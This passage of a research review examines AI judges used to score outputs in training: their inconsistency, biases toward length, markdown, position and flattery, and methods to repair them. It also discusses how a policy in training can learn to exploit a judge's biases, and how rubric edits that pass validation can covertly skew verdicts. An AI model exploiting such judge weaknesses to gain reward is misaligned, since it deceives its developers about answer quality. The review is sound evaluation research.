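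A hosted model does not always return the same verdict on the same input, even at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs through Google's cloud service. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on only 0.13% of comparisons in Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from 500 user prompts. The figure was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and, depending on the benchmark, between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects small differences in how the servers process batches of requests, but did not isolate the cause.

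Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on roughly seven comparisons in eight. On the others, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These figures imply that a single verdict matched Gemini's usual one about 97% of the time, compared with 90% in the worked example.

AI judges are less consistent when the choice is close and the temperature is higher. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, took 29 pairs of similarly good answers and asked two small OpenAI models to compare each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one. Here too the average hides a split, since the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while the most unstable question reached 56%. (A verdict can lose to the most common one more than half the time because the judges could also declare a tie.)

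Haldar and Hockenmaier found much lower consistency in three open-weight judges, each run three times with random sampling. On MT-Bench, chance-corrected agreement between runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of examples. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench when Norman and colleagues ran it at temperature zero. The two studies differ in other ways, but sampling probably accounts for much of the gap. Google's direct form of RLAIF avoids this source of noise because it doesn't sample a single score.

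Removing randomness made the judges more repeatable without making them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had Qwen3-32B judge whether summaries contained factual errors. With sampling switched off, its accuracy was 79.2%, about the same as the 79.4% average for a single sampled run, while taking the majority of three sampled runs gave 80.6%. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, but it was also the most swayed by the order of the answers and had the third-lowest agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench.

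A judge's inconsistency gives less protection if its verdicts vary mostly on answers of similar quality, as Yagubyan's pairs suggest, because a wrong verdict there does little harm. It gives no protection against consistent mistakes, such as a regular preference for polished but false answers. More votes don't correct these mistakes either. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 11 votes is needed, on average, to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, but the 50-vote verdict includes the judge's usual mistakes.

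Averaging over many outputs has a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same models at the top in all ten of Ayyagari's runs, even though some of its individual comparisons changed between runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, a GPT-4o Mini judge scored the same answers ten times. The averages were stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not always to separate models with similar scores. Over a long training run, too, a few percent of random variation will do little to stop a policy from learning the judge's usual preferences.

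AI judges vary more when the prompt or the model changes. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning and tested it on ten questions with two judges from the same company. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. The two judges agreed with each other on 76% of the 29 questions. Ayyagari found that changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs among ten ranked models. Switching between Gemini and the Sonnet judges reversed 18% to 29% of pairs, although some of that may come from answers cut short by a length limit.

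An AI judge's verdicts therefore stay consistent only while developers keep its prompt and version fixed. But these tests don't show which of the judge's preferences would persist if the prompt were reworded. If most of the verdicts that changed were close calls, rewording the prompt would change the random variation in its verdicts but wouldn't correct its consistent mistakes.

### How easily a model learns each kind of label

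The most direct way to compare predictability would be to collect human and AI votes on the same pairs of answers, train identical networks on each set, and measure how well each network predicts votes left out of its training. None of the studies discussed here reports this test. Dubois and colleagues had much of what it requires, but they used it to compare the resulting policies.

Even a perfect model of an evaluator can't predict random variation, so its accuracy on single votes can't exceed the evaluator's consistency. On the AlpacaFarm figures, that limit is between 65% and 73% for people and between 90% and 92% for GPT-4. A network that predicted 64% of human votes and 80% of GPT-4's might seem to have learned GPT-4's preferences better, even though its accuracy was closer to the limit for people. A test of which evaluator's preferences are easier to learn would have to compare predictions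 with each evaluator's usual verdict, based on many votes per pair. To test predictions of systematic errors, it would also need a trusted standard to show where that verdict is wrong.

The closest available evidence is in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024). They trained reward models on several public datasets, including HH-RLHF, which has human labels, and UltraFeedback, which has AI labels. They then flipped 30% of the training labels at random and measured how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept.

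Flipping votes should reduce accuracy more when the labels are already noisy. Flipping 30% of votes turns a 90–10 split into 66–34, which still shows a clear preference, but it turns a 65–35 split into 56–44, and a network needs many more examples to learn anything from a split that close. The table shows the share of accuracy that remained after flipping. It includes a second human dataset, LMSYS, which contains votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site.

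| Reward model built on | HH-RLHF (people) | UltraFeedback (AI) | LMSYS (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

These results don't show that AI labels are easier to learn than human ones. Results were weaker on HH-RLHF's human labels than on UltraFeedback's AI labels, especially for Llama 2 7B. But results on LMSYS, which also has human labels, were about as strong as those on UltraFeedback, so human labels can't fully explain the weak results on HH-RLHF. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, and HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses, which any evaluator would find hard to separate.

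To test the effect of noisy labels, Wu trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Modest noise barely reduced accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model when 10% of labels were flipped. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at about 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

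The smaller model's scores depended more on length as the labels became noisier. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, it fell back to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together near zero. Wu also reports a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is a rank correlation, which is a different measure. Going by the rank correlation, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

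When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information about which response people preferred, so the tendency to rank by length must come from the network or its training. This matters for the idea that human disagreement protects against prediction, because raters' random errors had a systematic effect on the network that learned from them. It learned less about quality and depended more on length, a simple feature that any policy can produce.

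Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, which nearly destroyed the signal. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less harm. People are probably least consistent on close pairs, so their noise could do more damage than flips spread evenly across all pairs. However, reversing every close pair is a systematic error, whereas raters who were merely unsure would get about half of those pairs right.

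To see how the damage would affect the choice of outputs, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best from groups of increasing size. The model trained with half its labels flipped gave its picks higher scores as the groups grew. The model trained on the original labels scored those same picks no higher than random ones.

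## Tests for length, position and style bias, and how far it can be repaired

A judge can be consistently wrong, so measuring its consistency doesn't reveal systematic errors. Researchers test for these biases directly by changing one feature of a comparison that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, while keeping the content fixed, and counting how often the verdict changes.

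Biases toward long answers, bold text and agreement with the user matter more in training than position bias, because a policy can change what it writes but usually can't choose whether the judge reads its answer first or second. If the order is random, a preference for the first answer adds noise to training, whereas a preference for long answers rewards the policy for padding.

### How a bias test works

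Position is the easiest bias to test, because a researcher can swap the order of two answers without changing the answers themselves. Suppose a judge reads answer X and then answer Y, and picks X. If it picks Y when Y is shown first, it has chosen the first answer both times, and its two verdicts contradict each other.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, tested judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. On overall quality, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders in 70.3% of comparisons. They picked whichever answer came first in 16.4% and whichever came second in 5.4%. Ties in one of the two orders probably account for the rest. The judges favored the first answer in all five languages, most strongly in English.

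Researchers draw two measures from such data. The flip rate is the share of comparisons on which the judge picks the same position both times, here 21.8%. The net lean is how much more often it favours one position than the other. A judge that picks the first position both times on half of its close calls, and the second position both times on the other half, has a high flip rate but no net lean.

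The choice of measure and set-up can make position bias look negligible or severe. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges pairs of identical answers and found a net lean of at most 0.04 on a scale that runs to 1. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports flip rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Soumik's judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on identical texts. The judges of summaries compared different texts and, in the condition that produced these rates, could not declare a tie.

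Length bias is harder to test, because adding words usually adds content. Soumik used a language model to expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the longer answer, minus the share on which it picks the shorter one. A judge that picked the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 10 times, with 10 ties, would score (30 − 10)/50, or +0.40.

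That was Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o (−0.04) was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly preferred the shorter answers. As a check, Soumik paired complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could tell when the extra length was useful, though three of them also favored longer answers that added nothing. A fuller explanation may help some readers even if it contains no new facts, in which case a tie isn't always the correct verdict.

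### Twelve biases in one benchmark

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) present JudgeBiasBench, which uses one procedure to test for twelve biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared, so each pair had a better answer and a worse one. For most of the biases, a language model then rewrote both, adding a tempting feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. In their example of authority bias, the better answer is simply that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The worse answer is that 0.11 is greater, and it cites an invented reference work.

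A judge that can't identify the larger number will make mistakes with or without the citation. To separate these mistakes from bias, the team took only the pairs that a judge got right before the change and measured the percentage it got wrong afterwards. The table shows these rates for one older judge and two from early 2025.

| Bias | What the test changes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
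|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Worse answer becomes longer | 66.0 | 11.2 | 22.5 |
| Authority | Worse answer cites authorities | 28.2 | 3.1 | 10.6 |
| Beauty | Worse answer has attractive formatting | 41.1 | 22.1 | 17.6 |
| Assertiveness | Worse answer sounds more confident | 35.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Sycophancy | Worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | 39.7 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone favours the worse answer | 22.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
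| Concreteness | Worse answer has more figures and technical terms | 45.5 | 1.7 | 10.0 |
| Bandwagon | A note claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 43.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 |
| Superficial reflection | A phrase suggesting second thoughts precedes the worse answer | 13.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Position | Worse answer moves to first place | 52.8 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Gender | Better answer opens with its writer's gender | 16.3 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
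| Race | Better answer opens with its writer's race | 21.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Overall | Average weighted by number of pairs | 35.2 | 10.2 | 11.8 |

The newer judges did much better, but the improvement was uneven. Spurious detail almost never misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but attractive formatting still overturned more than a fifth of its correct verdicts. Formatting is also one of the easiest features for a trained model to produce.

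Models fine-tuned specifically as judges did worse than general-purpose models. Prometheus 7B had an overall rate of 42.4 and Auto-J 13B 38.5, both higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning taught the judges to rely on surface features, although the judges are also small and built on older models.

The headline rates count only changes from right to wrong, so they overstate the systematic part of the problem. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of 93 of 4,504 pairs, or about 2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, a net loss of 22%. Some of Claude's changes in both directions may be random variation on close pairs, which a policy can't exploit. Others may be a systematic reaction against padding or flattery, which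 a policy could learn just as it learns a preference for them.

The team also used an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to filter the test items. After rewriting the answers, they kept only the pairs on which Gemini still agreed with the original human preference. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had accidentally reversed which answer was better, but it probably also removed pairs in which the added feature led Gemini to prefer the worse answer. The remaining pairs may therefore understate the bias of judges that share Gemini's weaknesses.

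The benchmark also covers reward models. They score one answer at a time, so the position test and the two tests that alter the surrounding context don't apply to them. On the other nine biases, the two best reward models had an overall rate of 11.4, and the other five ranged from 20.6 to 26.6. A good reward model is therefore about as easy to sway with these features as a good AI judge. You can't tell which reward models are hard to sway from their accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Two had almost the same accuracy, 83.0% and 83.1%, but the second was twice as easy to sway.

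### Judges released since

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges for bias in spring 2026, including models released that year. Position bias had nearly vanished in some, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the first answer winning between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. With GPT-5.4, one position won about 58% of the time, and with the small Qwen 3 8B, about 69%.

Position bias returned in many judges on difficult questions. Among the 16 judges that took both tests, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench conversations to 17% on the harder JudgeBench questions. GPT-4o mini went from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder questions; they answered most of them correctly, which leaves less room for the order to affect their verdicts.

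The correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become a small practical concern, at least with their prompt. But they didn't hold the content fixed, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the longer answers in MT-Bench are better on average, an unbiased judge should pick them more often, and a correlation of zero would mean that the judge penalizes length. Soumik's padded answers are a cleaner test, and three of the five judges preferred them.

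Soumik found the largest bias in formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10.

Some judges also fail in ways that no list of stylistic preferences would predict. Gupta and Joshi, for example, report that judges approved near-empty answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which superficial changes raised judges' scores. In the worst case, small changes led a safety judge to pass every harmful output in a test.

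### The same questions for people

Human raters are also biased, in some of the same ways. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed Anthropic's human preference data and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the reward models trained on their votes sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. As the previous section described, the AlpacaFarm raters seem to have preferred longer answers.

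Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that these preferences matter most on difficult tasks. A rater who can't check a proof in the time available may choose the longer or more plausible version. They give this as a reason for building their benchmark, but didn't measure how often it happens. AI judges have improved quickly on the benchmark. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. A strong AI judge therefore has little need to rely on style for questions like these, while a crowdworker may have only style to judge by.

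The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of evaluator is by Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. Their method, Bridge, assumes that a judge's score for an answer follows people's underlying preference, apart from a few measurable features that push it up or down:

judge's score = β × human preference + γ × feature

With several features, each has its own γ, which is positive if the judge values the feature more than people do and negative if it values the feature less. The team estimated γ for six judges on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. They began with 47 features, such as word count, tone and creativity, and grouped the ones that tended to occur together.

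Three differences held for all six judges. The judges valued length and creative, engaging writing less than people did, and they valued bold text more. For GPT-4.1, the estimated differences were −0.54 for length, −0.32 for creativity and engagement, and +0.25 for bold text. They were two to four times as large for the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. On technical questions, the team found no statistically significant differences, though the sample was smaller.

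The results on length compare judges with people, so a judge may still favour long answers, only less than people do. It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond Chatbot Arena and the one other dataset the team used. In *PRIMEAPE*, by contrast, judges favoured longer answers more than people did, by 4.7 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the six judges in the Bridge study.

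Differences between the human raters may explain part of this conflict. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their own questions and often want to be entertained, while paid annotators work through a list. The methods also differ, since Bridge estimates the effect of length separately from formatting and engagement, which tend to increase with length. A developer who reads that AI judges or people have a length bias therefore can't predict from this which evaluator would make a policy wordier.

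Evidence on formatting is more consistent. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs that differed only in markdown. On average, the two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from no preference in such a small sample. Four of the five AI judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Together with Maia Polo and colleagues' result on bold text, this suggests that AI judges reward visible structure for its own sake more than people do.

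People and AI judges both prefer agreement, and often prefer longer answers. Only AI judges seem to approve of near-empty answers, since an attentive person would reject them. A strong preference for markdown is at least much more common in AI judges than in people. It is less clear whether position bias is specific to AI judges, because these studies didn't include the swap test for people, and survey researchers have long known that the order of options affects people's answers too.

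The biases that AI judges share with human raters are probably the easiest for a policy to predict. Those specific to AI judges are less familiar but may be common among them. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the six judges' biases overlapped considerably, and suggest that similar training data and methods are the cause. A policy that has learned to score well with one such judge may therefore score well with the others, which would make rotating judges a less useful defence.

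### The case for auditing

Most of this evidence exists because AI judges are easy to experiment on. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in five weeks. They could also show a judge the same pair in the opposite order when it had no memory of the first reading, which is impossible with a person.

This is a large practical advantage because the tests need many verdicts. If a feature raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a researcher needs about 1,560 verdicts with the feature and the same number without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Testing twelve features takes about 37,000 verdicts. Soumik's best-performing configuration cost about a tenth of a cent per evaluation, so the audit would cost less than $40 and could run overnight.

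A researcher could run the same test on people by showing different versions to different raters. A company that already collects preference votes on a large scale could afford to do this once. But the result would describe one group of raters working under one set of instructions, so the company would have to repeat the test as raters left, gained experience or received new guidelines. It also could not retest last year's panel to check a suspicious result, whereas an AI judge with stored weights can be tested again years later.

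An audit of an AI judge can also lead directly to a correction. If a judge overvalues bullet points, the developer can add a sentence to its prompt, rerun it on every stored comparison and see exactly which verdicts change. Doing the same with people means writing new guidelines, training the raters and paying for all the votes again. A developer who can't edit the prompt, or finds that editing it doesn't work, can correct the scores afterwards. Bridge rearranges its equation to estimate what people would have preferred:

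estimated human preference = (judge's score − γ × feature) / β

Estimating β and γ takes human votes. In a test with only 20 to 320 votes, Maia Polo and colleagues left out the features and adjusted only how the judge's scores translate into people's verdicts. Even this correction predicted those verdicts better than the raw scores did. They note that features are hard to use with so few votes, so correcting a specific bias, such as a preference for bullet points, would probably take more votes. The method doesn't need access to the judge's weights, so it also works on judges available only through an API.

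This is a strong argument against having people score a policy's outputs directly, but a weaker one against RLHF, because researchers can also rerun and probe a reward model, as JudgeBiasBench does. They can't easily trace its errors to their origin, though. If a reward model overrates long answers, the raters may have preferred them, or the model may have learned to overrate them from noisy votes, as Wu's experiment with flipped labels suggests can happen. Correcting the error usually means collecting more votes or retraining the model, whereas a judge's prompt takes a minute to edit.

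Many audits compare AI judges with human votes, which have their own problems. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found vague instructions and no agreed definitions of the qualities being rated. Researchers who test AI judges often add to this confusion over definitions. One study gave its judge a different definition of "fluency" from the one the human raters had used, and another gave no definition. When the judge and raters disagree in such a study, the cause may be different instructions rather than bias in either.

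### What repairs have achieved

The most common repair for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik tested this on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how often the judges matched the human labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
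|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Swapping helped a little on MT-Bench, where people also often declared ties. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake, and Soumik advises against swapping there. For training, though, the lower score with swapping may be a more accurate measure of the judge. A judge that always picks the first answer will be right about half the time by luck, and swapping removes those lucky verdicts. A tie also does less harm in training than a wrong verdict, because it doesn't favour the worse answer.

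Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced formatting bias more, lowering the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. No method that Soumik tried reduced length bias across all the judges.

The best results on MT-Bench came from combining swapping, reasoning and a rubric. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who tracked only agreement would have missed this increase in formatting bias.

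The best-known repair for length bias is a statistical method, Length-controlled AlpacaEval, published in 2024 by members of the AlpacaFarm team. It estimates what a judge's verdict would have been if both answers had been equally long. Maia Polo and colleagues object that if people value length more than the judge does, removing the judge's preference for length moves its verdicts further from people's. They argue that developers should correct a judge only where it differs from people.

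That advice makes sense if the goal is to match human preference. It would be wrong for a developer who wants concise answers and considers people's preference for length a mistake, because a correction fitted to human votes also brings in the voters' biases. The right choice depends on the standard the developer intends, which can't be determined from the judge's scores or the human votes.

Developers can also retrain the judge. Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that contained subtle errors and a feature judges tend to favor, then trained judges to reject them. The overall rate on JudgeBiasBench for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.9 to 10.8, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far stronger model. The same training without these answers reduced it only to 20.7. For a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 31.2 after ordinary training and 9.3 after training with these answers and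 a new objective.

However, another result in the same experiment suggests that the training may have overcorrected. A judge that ignored the tempting features would have about the same accuracy with and without them. Before training, adding the features lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4%. After training, adding them raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%. The retrained reward models show the same pattern.

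A likely explanation is that features such as confident wording or attractive formatting nearly always accompanied the worse answer, both in the new training examples and in the test. The judge could therefore learn to treat them as signs of a bad answer. That would be the opposite bias, and a policy trained against such a judge could gain reward by being needlessly terse or tentative. To rule this out, the test would need pairs in which the better answer has these features.

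In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in three stages. It learned first to apply explicit rubrics, then to ignore changes in order, length and formatting, and finally to give consistent verdicts whether it scored answers one at a time or compared them. Agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% for the original 8-billion-parameter model to 76.8%. Without the second stage, which targeted bias, agreement still reached 75.7%.

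The gain in agreement therefore came mostly from the other two stages, so it is a poor measure of how much bias the second stage removed. Yang and colleagues found a smaller improvement in consistency. The judge's separate scores matched its direct comparisons of the same answers 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%. On about a third of the pairs, the winner could still depend on whether the developer used scores or comparisons.

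### What an audit can miss

A judge's instructions are easy to edit, but this is also a weakness. Developers usually check a new rubric by measuring the judge's agreement with trusted labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that natural-looking edits can pass this check and still shift the judge's verdicts in one direction on other kinds of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Policies trained on the altered verdicts acquired the same shift.

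Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for harmful edits, so these figures measure how bad the problem can get, not how often a well-meant edit causes it. Checking against more benchmarks and combining several judges reduced the shift but did not remove it. New instructions to human raters could have similar side effects. But people have their own sense of what is harmful and may object to an instruction that produces strange results, while an AI judge can apply a revised rubric to a million outputs before anyone reads them.

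Most AI judges can explain their verdicts, but the explanations may not reveal such problems. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies of these explanations had measured whether the reasons were coherent or stable, but not whether they were faithful, meaning that they described what had actually produced the verdict. A judge swayed by bold text could write a plausible paragraph about accuracy. Human raters are no better in this respect, as Wu's participants showed when they gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. With an AI judge, though, a researcher can test directly whether bold text affected the verdict by removing it and asking again.

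Anyone who can query the judge can run that kind of experiment, including people who want to raise their own model's scores. A policy in training in effect does the same, because each of its outputs gets a score. An auditor has to think of a feature before testing it, and needs trusted labels to know which verdicts are wrong. The policy needs neither, because training reinforces whatever scores well. An auditor working from the twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench would not have been led to try a nearly empty answer.

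## Judges that share a model or training data with what they judge

A judge that overrates bold text will overrate it in any answer. Other errors depend on how closely the judge is related to the policy. The judge may favour answers from its own model or family. It may have learned the same falsehoods as the policy and so approve the policy's mistakes. Its verdicts may also be easier for a related policy to predict.

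Favour, shared mistakes and prediction affect training differently, though people often cite evidence for one as if it established the others. Favour raises a policy's reward even if the policy has learned nothing about its judge. Shared mistakes, as explained earlier, give a policy no reward for modelling its judge. Researchers have studied favour and shared mistakes far more than prediction.

### Whether judges recognise their own writing

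Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked it to pick the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

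The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose almost linearly with it. Copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship between accuracy and preference.

The correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have moved the recognition and preference scores together. Many verdicts were also unstable. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference on 25% of pairs and Llama 2's on 89%.

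In a simpler experiment, each summary had a label naming its source. On one of the two sets of articles, both GPT models preferred the summary labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

If judges favour only text they recognise as their own, a developer can avoid the problem by using a different model as the judge. But the evidence on whether models can reliably recognise their own text is contested, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which cites a test of ten models in which recognition rarely exceeded chance.

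### The preference for familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find probable, whoever wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing tokens it considered probable.

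The team tested eight judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. When voters had preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When voters had preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

Noise in the votes could produce much of that gap. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so a mistaken vote would usually go against GPT-4. Suppose 5% of votes differ from what most voters would say. A judge that always sided with the majority would then disagree with about 37% of the votes against GPT-4 and almost none of the votes for it. Its gap would be about 0.36 even with no self-preference.

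The perplexity results don't depend on that measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the comparisons by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six open models favoured the more familiar, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. When the answers had similar perplexity, most of the models treated their own answers and other models' answers alike. The team couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest gap, so they couldn't test the explanation on it.

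*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested the idea on judges that never saw their own answers. In all four model families tested, judges gave candidates from their own family more support than other judges gave the same candidates. Answers from the judge's own family also had a mean log-probability per token 0.69 higher than other answers, so a typical token was about twice as probable. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A significant part remained, so familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the judge's later training data also influence self-preference.

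A judge's tendency to favor familiar text matters more for training than its ability to recognize its own output, because it can benefit any policy that learned from similar data. Such a policy tends to write what the judge would have written, even if another company built it. The policy's own probabilities are also a rough measure of how familiar a text is to the judge. Using a different model as the judge therefore gives limited protection if both models learned from much the same text.

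The effect is easiest to calculate when the judge and the starting policy are the same model. Suppose that the judge's score is the answer's quality, q, plus a familiarity bonus of γ log ρ, and that all answers are equally long. As in the RLHF formula, ρ is the starting model's probability for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest reward then gives each answer a probability proportional to

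ρ^(1 + γ/β) × e^(q/β)

Suppose the starting model was ten times as likely to write one of two equally good answers as the other. Without the bonus, the trained policy keeps the odds at 10 to 1. If γ equals β, the odds become 100 to 1. Training with the bonus makes the policy's most common habits more common, even if the policy learns nothing about its judge.

### How much of the favour is deserved

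A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where the answers could be verified. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that only it or the other model had solved, it was right 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, but such cases were rare. On mathematics and factual questions, stronger models were more likely to choose their own answers when those were wrong.

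A judge that prefers its own wrong answer could be mistaken about the problem without favouring itself. If it believes the answer is 12, it will probably approve any solution that ends in 12. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by taking questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replacing that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. They measured self-preference as the extra probability that the judge gave to its own bad answer over the other model's.

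They repeated four earlier experiments this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The table shows some of the results. The probabilities are averages from the judge's output, so they differ from the verdict counts Chen and colleagues report.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over the control, in points |
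|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Factual questions | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The last row is a serious problem for the claim that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own. On the same two news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave other models' inferior summaries a higher probability than their own. But the larger Qwen and Llama judges still showed substantial excess self-preference on factual questions, so the low overall figure doesn't show that strong judges are impartial.

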